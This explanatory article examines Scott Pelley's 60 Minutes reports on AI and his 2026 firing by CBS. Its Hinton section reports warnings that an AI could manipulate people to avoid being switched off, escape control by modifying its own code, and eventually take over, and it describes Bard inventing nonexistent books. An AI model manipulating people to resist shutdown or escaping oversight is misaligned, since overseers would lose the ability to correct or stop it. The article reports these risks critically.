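The best reporting in the two segments came from checking Bard's book recommendations. Manyika had asked Bard about inflation, and it wrote an essay and recommended five books. Days later, 60 Minutes looked for the books and found that none existed. According to AIwire, one was *The Inflation Wars*, which Bard attributed to Peter Temin, a real economist. Pelley told viewers that the industry calls such confident errors hallucinations, and Pichai admitted that nobody had solved the problem.

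### The Bengali claim

60 Minutes doesn't seem to have checked the next claim in the same way. Pelley described what researchers call emergent properties, which are skills an AI system develops that its makers didn't expect. His example was a Google program that "adapted, on its own" when someone typed a request in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". Manyika added that after very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali". 60 Minutes repeated on Twitter that the program had spoken a language "it was never trained to know", according to Fox News.

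Google had in fact trained the program on Bengali. A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM, the language model underneath Bard. Margaret Mitchell, who had once co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM lists Bengali in the training data, the text a model learns from. That data held 780 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BuzzFeed News reported that Bengali made up 0.026% of it, and The Daily Beast put the amount at roughly 194 million tokens, which is hundreds of books' worth.

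Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, and had then picked up translation and question-answering "on its own". This is a much smaller claim than Pelley's. Pichai had gone a little further at a Google conference in 2022, saying PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

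That was wrong too, as *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) showed a month after the broadcast. Cherry and Foster worked at Google. The three used software to find passages in PaLM's training data that mixed English with another language, then searched those passages for pairs of sentences with the same meaning. They found more than 30 million pairs across 44 languages, including Bengali, with at least thousands for every language. Google had included the pairs unintentionally, as part of the web pages, books and conversations it collected.

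The same study partly supports Google's version, though. Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models without the translated pairs and tested them on widely used languages such as French. A model with 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, lost 7.4 points on a standard score for translation into English. A model with 8 billion lost only 2 to 3 points in several tests. PaLM had 540 billion, so it may have depended even less on the translated pairs, although nobody ran that test at full size or on Bengali. PaLM probably did learn a good deal about translation without anyone deliberately training it to translate. But viewers would have understood Pelley to mean that it had learned a language that was not in its training data at all.

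Bender objected to Manyika's part as well. "What does 'all of Bengali' actually mean?" she asked. "How was this tested?" Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute and no relation to Margaret, hoped a journalist would review the whole segment as a case study in how not to cover AI. Google had dismissed Margaret Mitchell in a dispute over a critical paper that Bender co-wrote, but their main objection doesn't depend on their motives. Anyone could check it in Google's paper, as Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* did.

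The magazine attributed the false sentence to Pichai, but the speaker labels in Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript* show that it was part of the narration. Someone at Google may have given the producers that impression, and Manyika's answer did not correct it. But a correspondent is responsible for his own script, and Google had published the paper the year before.

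CBS did not respond on the record to BuzzFeed News, and the sentence is still in its transcript. In an editor's note there, CBS says only that it edited the text to match the video. CBS did correct the Kai-Fu Lee report, which had credited him with funding 140 AI companies instead of 50. The Bengali error was more serious, because it misled people about what the technology could do. Margaret Mitchell complained that 60 Minutes had amplified it "to millions". Nielsen's published ratings cover whole programmes, so they don't show how many people watched this segment or the others.

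### Hinton's warning

Pelley's next AI report ran for 13 minutes and had one guest, Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent decades on neural networks, programs made of layers of simple connected units. Pelley gave a fair account of them for a general audience, using Google DeepMind's football-playing robots, which he had shown in April. He explained that when a robot scores, a message goes back through the layers and strengthens the connections that led to the goal, and that when it makes a mistake, the connections that led to the mistake are weakened.

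Pelley opened CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023) by asking, "Does humanity know what it's doing?" Hinton said no. Pelley then asked whether AI systems could understand, were intelligent, had experiences of their own and were conscious. Hinton said yes to everything except consciousness, which he expected them to develop in time.

Pelley then asked the questions a doubtful viewer might ask. When he asked how people could not know how these systems work, since people had designed them, Hinton said people had designed only the learning method, which was a bit like designing the principle of evolution. Pelley also asked why a malevolent system couldn't just be turned off. Hinton said it would be able to manipulate people, having learned how from every novel and all of Machiavelli. He also worried that systems might escape control by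 writing computer code to modify themselves.

Hinton expected the greatest benefits in health care, where AI could already read medical images about as well as radiologists and was helping to design drugs. The dangers he named were mass unemployment, fake news, bias in hiring and policing, battlefield robots and, eventually, a takeover by the machines. He wanted researchers to run experiments to understand AI better, and governments to regulate it and agree on a world treaty banning military robots. Even then, he said, he couldn't see a path that guaranteed safety. Pelley summarized these proposals in one sentence of narration and did not say what the regulations should require.

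Pelley asked Hinton about an AI takeover, "Why would they want to?" Much of the argument over AI risk depends on the answer. Hinton said only that it wasn't clear people could stop AI systems from ever wanting to, and viewers never learned how a program trained to predict words might come to want anything.

Pelley was also too easily satisfied by the evidence that chatbots understand. Hinton typed a riddle into OpenAI's GPT-4. In the riddle, the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. Pelley introduced this as a test "to prove" that predicting words takes intelligence, but one riddle, chosen by the person making the argument, can't prove that. He could have asked Yann LeCun, who was already one of the best-known sceptics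 about an AI takeover. Pelley had just named LeCun as one of Hinton's collaborators and a fellow winner of computing's highest prize.

### Hassabis's timetable

Hassabis appeared in the 2023 Google report, where he told Pelley that people were "an infinitely adaptable species". Pelley went back to see him after Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins.

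In CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, Hassabis told Pelley that AGI was five to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2035. Asked what 2030 would look like, he described a system that "really understands everything around you", as quoted in 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind on what's next for Gemini, AGI, and AI self-awareness*. In May 2026 he said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that AGI could arrive in four years or even sooner, at or before the early end of the range he gave Pelley.

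He said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut that to months or even weeks. He also said the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. Much of those ten years is spent testing drugs in patients, which faster design does not shorten, but CBS's article on the interview leaves this out.

Hassabis was frank about his fears that people would use AI to do harm and that humans would lose control of systems as they became more autonomous. He told Pelley that competition between companies and countries could become "a race to the bottom for safety", as quoted by VentureBeat (2025). He called for international coordination and for teaching AI systems values much as one would teach a child. Because Hassabis was running one of the competitors, the obvious next question was what Google would delay or give up to avoid such a race,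 but there is no sign in CBS's article that Pelley asked it.

Pelley pressed harder on self-awareness, which he had also raised in both 2023 reports. He asked whether DeepMind was trying to build a self-aware system. Hassabis said that this was not an explicit goal, though it might happen anyway. He added that a machine could behave like a person without having the same sensations, because it runs on silicon. He also said that AI still lacked imagination and could not yet propose a new hypothesis.

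Pelley tested Astra, a DeepMind assistant that could see through a camera. 60 Minutes chose the paintings he showed it, which was better than letting Google choose. But one was Edward Hopper's "Automat", a famous painting that was probably in Astra's training data.

### Access and missing critics

Google's cooperation made two of these reports possible. Before the 2023 broadcast, CBS News advertised in *Google unveils never-before-seen text-to-video AI tool* that Pelley "is given access" to Google's campus and its London laboratory. All six people who spoke to him about Google's work were Google employees. Pelley mentioned that a few employees had quit, some because they thought Google was moving too fast, but he interviewed none of them, and the report gave outside critics one sentence near the end. In 2025 he returned to DeepMind's offices and tried a product that Google had released only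 to selected testers. The Hinton interview depended least on a company, since Hinton had left Google and could speak freely about it.

None of the four reports includes an interview with an independent critic of the main guest, though another CBS report did include one. In September 2026, David Pogue of CBS's Sunday Morning interviewed Hinton for CBS News' *AI risks* (2026) and also asked Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI programme, whether warnings like Hinton's should be taken seriously.

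Pelley usually made the most sweeping statements in the later reports himself, in his narration. He said that a machine "taught itself how to speak to humans like a peer" and that Google "lies somewhere in the optimistic middle" of the debate, although he interviewed nobody from either end of it. Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial intelligence could end disease, lead to "radical abundance"* preserves his introduction of Hassabis as "a genius who may hold the cards of our future". His guests were often more careful. Manyika said Bard was "just predicting the next word", and Pichai acknowledged that some people thought these programs merely repeated what they had seen online. In his Haditha and electronic waste stories, Pelley had compared what people told him with documents and other witnesses. In the AI reports he relied much more on the guests and their demonstrations, except for the check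 on Bard's invented books.

Pelley doesn't appear to have set out a position on AI outside the programme. He came closest in 2023, when he told Manyika he wondered "if humanity is diminished by this enormous capability that we're developing". Manyika, a Google executive, said it was not.

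## Why did CBS fire him in 2026, and what has he done since?

CBS says it fired Pelley for how he behaved at a staff meeting on 1 June 2026. Pelley says he was defending a programme that its new owner was wrecking to please President Trump. Few people dispute what he said at the meeting, but the two sides disagree about nearly everything that led up to it.

### New owners

In 2024 Trump sued CBS over how 60 Minutes had edited an interview with Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in that year's election. CBS's parent company, Paramount, needed federal approval to merge with Skydance, a film company run by David Ellison, so it had a strong reason not to anger Trump once he was back in office.

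Bill Owens, the executive producer of 60 Minutes, resigned in April 2025 because he felt he had lost his independence. Owens had once been Pelley's producer and, Pelley says, saved his life in a firefight in Iraq. On 27 April Pelley ended the programme with a tribute to Owens in which he also criticised Paramount, the network's owner, something correspondents rarely do on air. He told viewers that Paramount had begun supervising the programme's content in new ways while it sought approval for the merger, but that it had not blocked any story.

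In a commencement speech at Wake Forest University that spring, Pelley said that journalism, universities and freedom of speech were all "under attack". He also spoke of an "insidious fear", which he called "the fear to speak in America". The Washington Examiner column *Sanctimonious Scott Pelley finds out no one is indispensable* (2026) pointed out that nobody had stopped him from saying so. But Pelley was talking about people who keep quiet to avoid trouble, and his speaking freely reveals little about them.

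Paramount settled Trump's lawsuit for $16 million in July 2025, and the merger went through in August. Noveck (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *‘My first response is, it started in 1968 — not a bad run’*, that the settlement angered some of the staff. In October Paramount made Bari Weiss editor-in-chief of CBS News, a new post. Weiss had founded The Free Press, a news and opinion site, and had never worked in television news.

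In December Weiss pulled a report by the correspondent Sharyn Alfonsi about migrants the Trump administration had sent to CECOT, a prison in El Salvador. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), people familiar with Weiss's thinking said she only wanted more reporting first, while longtime staff thought her motives were political. The report ran a month later. Paramount was trying to buy Warner Bros. Discovery at the time and argued that regulators would approve its bid more readily than Netflix's rival bid. The staff therefore had some reason to be suspicious, though that isn't evidence of what Weiss intended.

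Poynter (2026) reported that on 28 May 2026 Weiss replaced Tanya Simon, who had run 60 Minutes for about a year, with Nick Bilton. Bilton had been a technology columnist for The New York Times before making documentaries. Alfonsi, the correspondent Cecilia Vega and the executive editor, Draggan Mihailovich, also lost their jobs. Weiss and Tom Cibrowski, the president of CBS News, told staff that they were "building a show that thrives in the 21st century".

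Falling ratings can't have been the reason. The season averaged 9.1 million viewers an episode, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and Simon told her staff that this was 9% more than the year before. A busy year of news, including a war with Iran, may have contributed to the increase.

### The staff meeting

Bilton held his first staff meeting the following Monday, 1 June. Some reports give a different date, but his letter dismissing Pelley, sent on the evening of 2 June, refers to the meeting as "yesterday".

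Pelley was already annoyed by an introductory email in which Bilton reminded the staff that it was no longer 1968 and petrol no longer cost 32 cents a gallon. He described the meeting in an interview with The New York Times, summarised in AP's *Takeaways from Scott Pelley’s emotional interview about his ’60 Minutes’ demise*. About 50 people had come expecting Weiss to explain the firings, but Weiss wasn't there. CBS had put out bagels, and Bilton read a statement from his phone.

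Pelley asked Bilton why CBS had fired his colleagues, said he had "slender qualifications" for the job and told him he would never be welcome. When Bilton said that Weiss loved the programme, Pelley replied, "She's murdering '60 Minutes,'" and said CBS had brought her in to kill it. Schoenbaum (2026) reports in *Scott Pelley said Bari Weiss was ‘murdering’ 60 Minutes* that the news site Status said it had a recording.

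The next day Cibrowski asked Pelley to meet with him, Weiss and Bilton. Pelley set aside an hour, but says the meeting lasted about ten minutes. By his account, he asked Weiss about the firings of Simon, Vega and Alfonsi one at a time, and each time she said, "I'm not answering that question." Cibrowski kept saying that the conversation was over. Bilton's letter arrived that evening.

Mediaite's *New 60 Minutes Boss Fires Scott Pelley in Scorched-Earth Letter* printed the full letter, which is the main statement of CBS's case. Bilton wrote that he had phoned Pelley and invited him to dinner, but that Pelley "rejected that overture and chose ambush instead". He said he welcomed "respectful debate", but that Pelley had treated him with "remarkable incivility and contempt" in front of the staff when Pelley could have spoken to him privately. CBS dismissed Pelley "for cause", meaning it claimed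 that his conduct justified firing him immediately.

Weiss told staff on 3 June that she only wanted to work in a newsroom "built on trust and mutual respect", as quoted by Poynter. She said Pelley had broken that foundation on Monday and that management had tried "to find a way back".

CBS has a good case about Monday. Pelley compared his questions to the hard ones that 60 Minutes is known for, but he went beyond asking questions when he told his new boss, in front of the staff, that he would never be welcome. Pelley had also turned down the chance to talk in private.

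The claim that management tried to reconcile with Pelley is weaker. Pelley called it a lie and said nobody at Tuesday's meeting had suggested any step towards a resolution. Bilton told staff he had made "repeated attempts" to talk to Pelley over the weekend, but that was before the confrontation, so he can't have been trying to resolve it. That leaves one short meeting, which the two sides describe differently. Pelley doesn't claim to have offered a compromise there either.

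Some people at CBS thought he had been daring Weiss to fire him, according to ARY News' *Nick Bilton fires Scott Pelley*. Pelley said losing his job was the "furthest thing from my mind". That is a little hard to believe, because he says CBS took the anchor's job from him in 2017 for complaining to management.

He has also been inconsistent about whether he wanted to stay. In a statement on the night of the firing that reads like a resignation, he said the principles he held dear were gone, "and so I must leave as well". A few days later he told The New York Times that he had intended to stay and influence the programme from inside. By October he thought he would probably have quit by then anyway, according to *Ahead of ISU visit, former '60 Minutes' correspondent Scott Pelley says* (Denham, 2026), a report by an Illinois public radio station.

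### The Minneapolis report

Pelley's statement, which Daring Fireball's *Scott Pelley on Leaving ‘60 Minutes’* reproduced in full, addressed more than the firings. He wrote that management had told him "to inject falsehoods and bias into a politically sensitive story" and to include unverified assertions, and that he had ignored or refused every such instruction. He said that politicians had been invited to choose which correspondent would interview them, and that incompetence had brought the programme within 19 minutes of not getting on the air. He wrote that the new owner was throwing 60 Minutes away "apparently to curry a moment of favor with the Trump administration".

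CBS replied that there was "no political interference at CBS News, not from ownership, not from Bari Weiss", only the normal back and forth between an editor and a correspondent.

In the New York Times interview, released on 7 June, Pelley identified the story left unnamed in the statement. It was his report on the deaths of Renee Good and Alex Pretti, two US citizens whom federal immigration agents shot in Minneapolis in separate incidents in January 2026, during a crackdown on illegal immigration. Trump administration officials had called Good and Pretti domestic terrorists.

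The report was what television journalists call a "crash", a story finished on the day of broadcast. Pelley said that he and his colleagues had already taken care to show that protesters could be aggressive. Techdirt quotes him as saying that they had included a picture of Pretti, taken before the day he died, kicking out a taillight on a police car. Everyone approved the script. Pelley said that Weiss emailed Simon with further requests about four hours after the noon deadline.

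One requested change, as Pelley put it, was "Can we make the protesters look more violent?" The other was to describe Good as driving towards the officer who shot her, which Pelley said the video didn't show. He resisted the changes, and the report went ahead.

CBS doesn't deny that Weiss sent the email. It told AP that she had made four points, which "had no political motivation" and were meant only to make the report "strong, fair, and accurate". It added that the final version didn't include everything she raised.

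The 1 February broadcast took its title from Republican Senator Rand Paul's question, "Who can you kill and when can you kill them?" Paul told Pelley he had watched the video of Pretti's death again and again. He said it showed Pretti retreating as the agents advanced, then turning to help a woman they had pushed to the ground, before an agent grabbed him from behind. "I saw no evidence of him assaulting the police," Paul said, as quoted in Mediaite's *60 Minutes Goes Hard At Trump Crackdown That Sparked Killings And Unrest*.

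Pelley also interviewed two former federal investigators of police shootings. Sam Trepel, who had worked for the Justice Department, said it wasn't clear why the shooting of Pretti would be justified. Daniel Altman, who had worked for Customs and Border Protection, said the government wasn't following its established procedures for investigating the deaths.

Pelley's report criticized the government, but the main critic he chose for it was a senator from the president's own party. Paul also put part of the blame on the city's mayor, Jacob Frey. He told Pelley that Frey's refusal to cooperate with federal authorities was "a significant part of the problem", Fox News reported.

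The request about Good's car is the easier of the two to check. Footage of the shooting shows the car rolling forward while the agent, Jonathan Ross, stands near its front left corner. Its wheels turn to the right, away from him, and he fires as it passes. For a moment the car was arguably moving towards him, so an editor could have asked about the wording in good faith. But a viewer who heard only that Good was "driving toward the officer" would probably have thought she was trying to run him over, and the footage doesn't establish that. A court may now have to examine this, because on 1 October Good's family sued the government and several immigration officials for wrongful death, according to AP's *Renee Good's family sues US government, immigration officials over her killing* (2026).

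The request about the protesters is harder to judge, because Pelley was paraphrasing an email that Simon, not he, had received. "I don't have the quote," he said, "but that's what was communicated to me." Asking for more footage of violence by protesters would be an ordinary note if such footage existed and bore on the shootings, but asking a correspondent to make people look more violent than they were would be asking for a distortion. CBS could clear this up by publishing the email, which it only described.

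Some other evidence supports Pelley's side. In January CBS News reported, citing two unnamed officials, that Ross had suffered internal bleeding. Weiss had pushed for that story despite the concerns of journalists at the network, according to Newswav's *Bari Weiss pushed story on ICE agent’s alleged injuries after shooting*. Video showed Ross walking around after the shooting. Vega also said, after CBS dismissed her, that her teams had faced "efforts to insert political bias into our stories". She had a grievance of her own, but she was describing other stories.

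Together, this evidence makes it likely that Weiss pushed for coverage more favourable to the administration's version of the Minneapolis shootings. It doesn't show that she knowingly asked for anything false, as the word "falsehoods" suggests, or that Ellison or the White House was involved. The report ran without the changes Pelley objected to, and he kept his job for another four months. TV Insider's *’60 Minutes’: Scott Pelley Interviews Fierce Trump Critic Over ICE Killings* noted speculation in early February that he and Alfonsi might lose their posts, but when Weiss removed much of the senior staff in May, she kept him. That suggests the meeting, more than the Minneapolis report, led to his firing.

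### For and against the firing

Jeff Fager, a former executive producer of 60 Minutes, said Pelley had "the most remarkable body of work in the history of the broadcast" and that he couldn't imagine running the programme without him. Fager was not a neutral judge, because he had worked with Pelley for years.

Tom Jones, Poynter's media writer, conceded that most people who spoke to a new boss as Pelley had would be in serious trouble. But he thought CBS should have waited a few days for things to cool down, because firing someone so respected would damage its credibility and newsroom morale. He was more worried by what Pelley and Vega had said about political bias than by the quarrel. His verdict seems the most sensible, since it doesn't depend on Pelley having behaved well.

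Conservative commentators mostly thought Pelley had brought his firing on himself. Bonilla (2026) called his performance a "pompous flameout" in *Scott Pelley FIRED From CBS News After ‘60 Minutes’ Crashout*, written for the media-watch site NewsBusters. The Washington Examiner's columnist argued that everyone at the network would have seen Bilton as a pushover if he had kept Pelley.

The column also accused Pelley of damaging 60 Minutes himself through years of political bias. It contrasted his gentle treatment of President Biden in 2023 with his interview of a founder of Moms for Liberty, a group that campaigns against sexually explicit books in schools. Pelley repeatedly interrupted her and called her evasive. He then said in his narration that the group used "a tactic of outrage politics", which she had no chance to answer. The criticism of that segment is reasonable, but CBS didn't give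 bias as a reason for firing him.

The three remaining correspondents, Lesley Stahl, Bill Whitaker and Jon Wertheim, were angry about the firings but decided to stay for now. "We don't want to see '60 Minutes' die," they wrote to colleagues in a memo quoted by Fortune (2026). They said they had received assurances that they could work without interference. Pelley, who hadn't spoken to them, doubted that anyone could trust those assurances.

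The CBS Evening News paid tribute to Pelley the day after he was fired. Tony Dokoupil, who now had Pelley's old job as anchor, called him "in some ways a man from another era" and added that he didn't mean this as criticism.

### Since June

Later in June, Pelley signed with Creative Artists Agency, which also represents Stahl, according to Mediaite's *Scott Pelley Signs With CAA After His ’60 Minutes’ Ouster*.

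Pelley does not appear to have sued CBS. Less than two weeks after the dismissal, Swann (2026) asked a lawyer about a possible lawsuit in *Will Scott Pelley Sue CBS News After Being Fired From 60 Minutes?*, but none was publicly known by early December. A private settlement or arbitration might never become public.

On 3 August Columbia Journalism School announced that Pelley and Alfonsi would be journalists in residence for the academic year. In these part-time posts, they advise students, give lectures and contribute to the Columbia Journalism Review. *Former '60 Minutes' correspondents Pelley, Alfonsi go from newsroom to classroom* (Noveck, 2026) reports that Jelani Cobb, the school's dean, contacted Pelley the day after CBS fired him. Pelley said it was "a critical time for a free press".

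He made the same argument before a talk at Illinois State University on 27 October, telling Denham that "there is no democracy without journalism". He said he hadn't watched 60 Minutes since his dismissal. On 14 November the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists and publishes Jones's column, honoured him for lifetime achievement.

On 4 December, in his first Instagram update since leaving CBS, Pelley gave his fullest account of his plans (Anastasakos, 2026, *Fired ‘60 Minutes’ Star Shares Big Update on Life After CBS*). He said he was working on a documentary and a writing project, travelling on a national speaking tour and lecturing at Columbia. He wrote that he had "never been busier" and had "never had more fun". He also said other projects were "in development" and promised more news soon.
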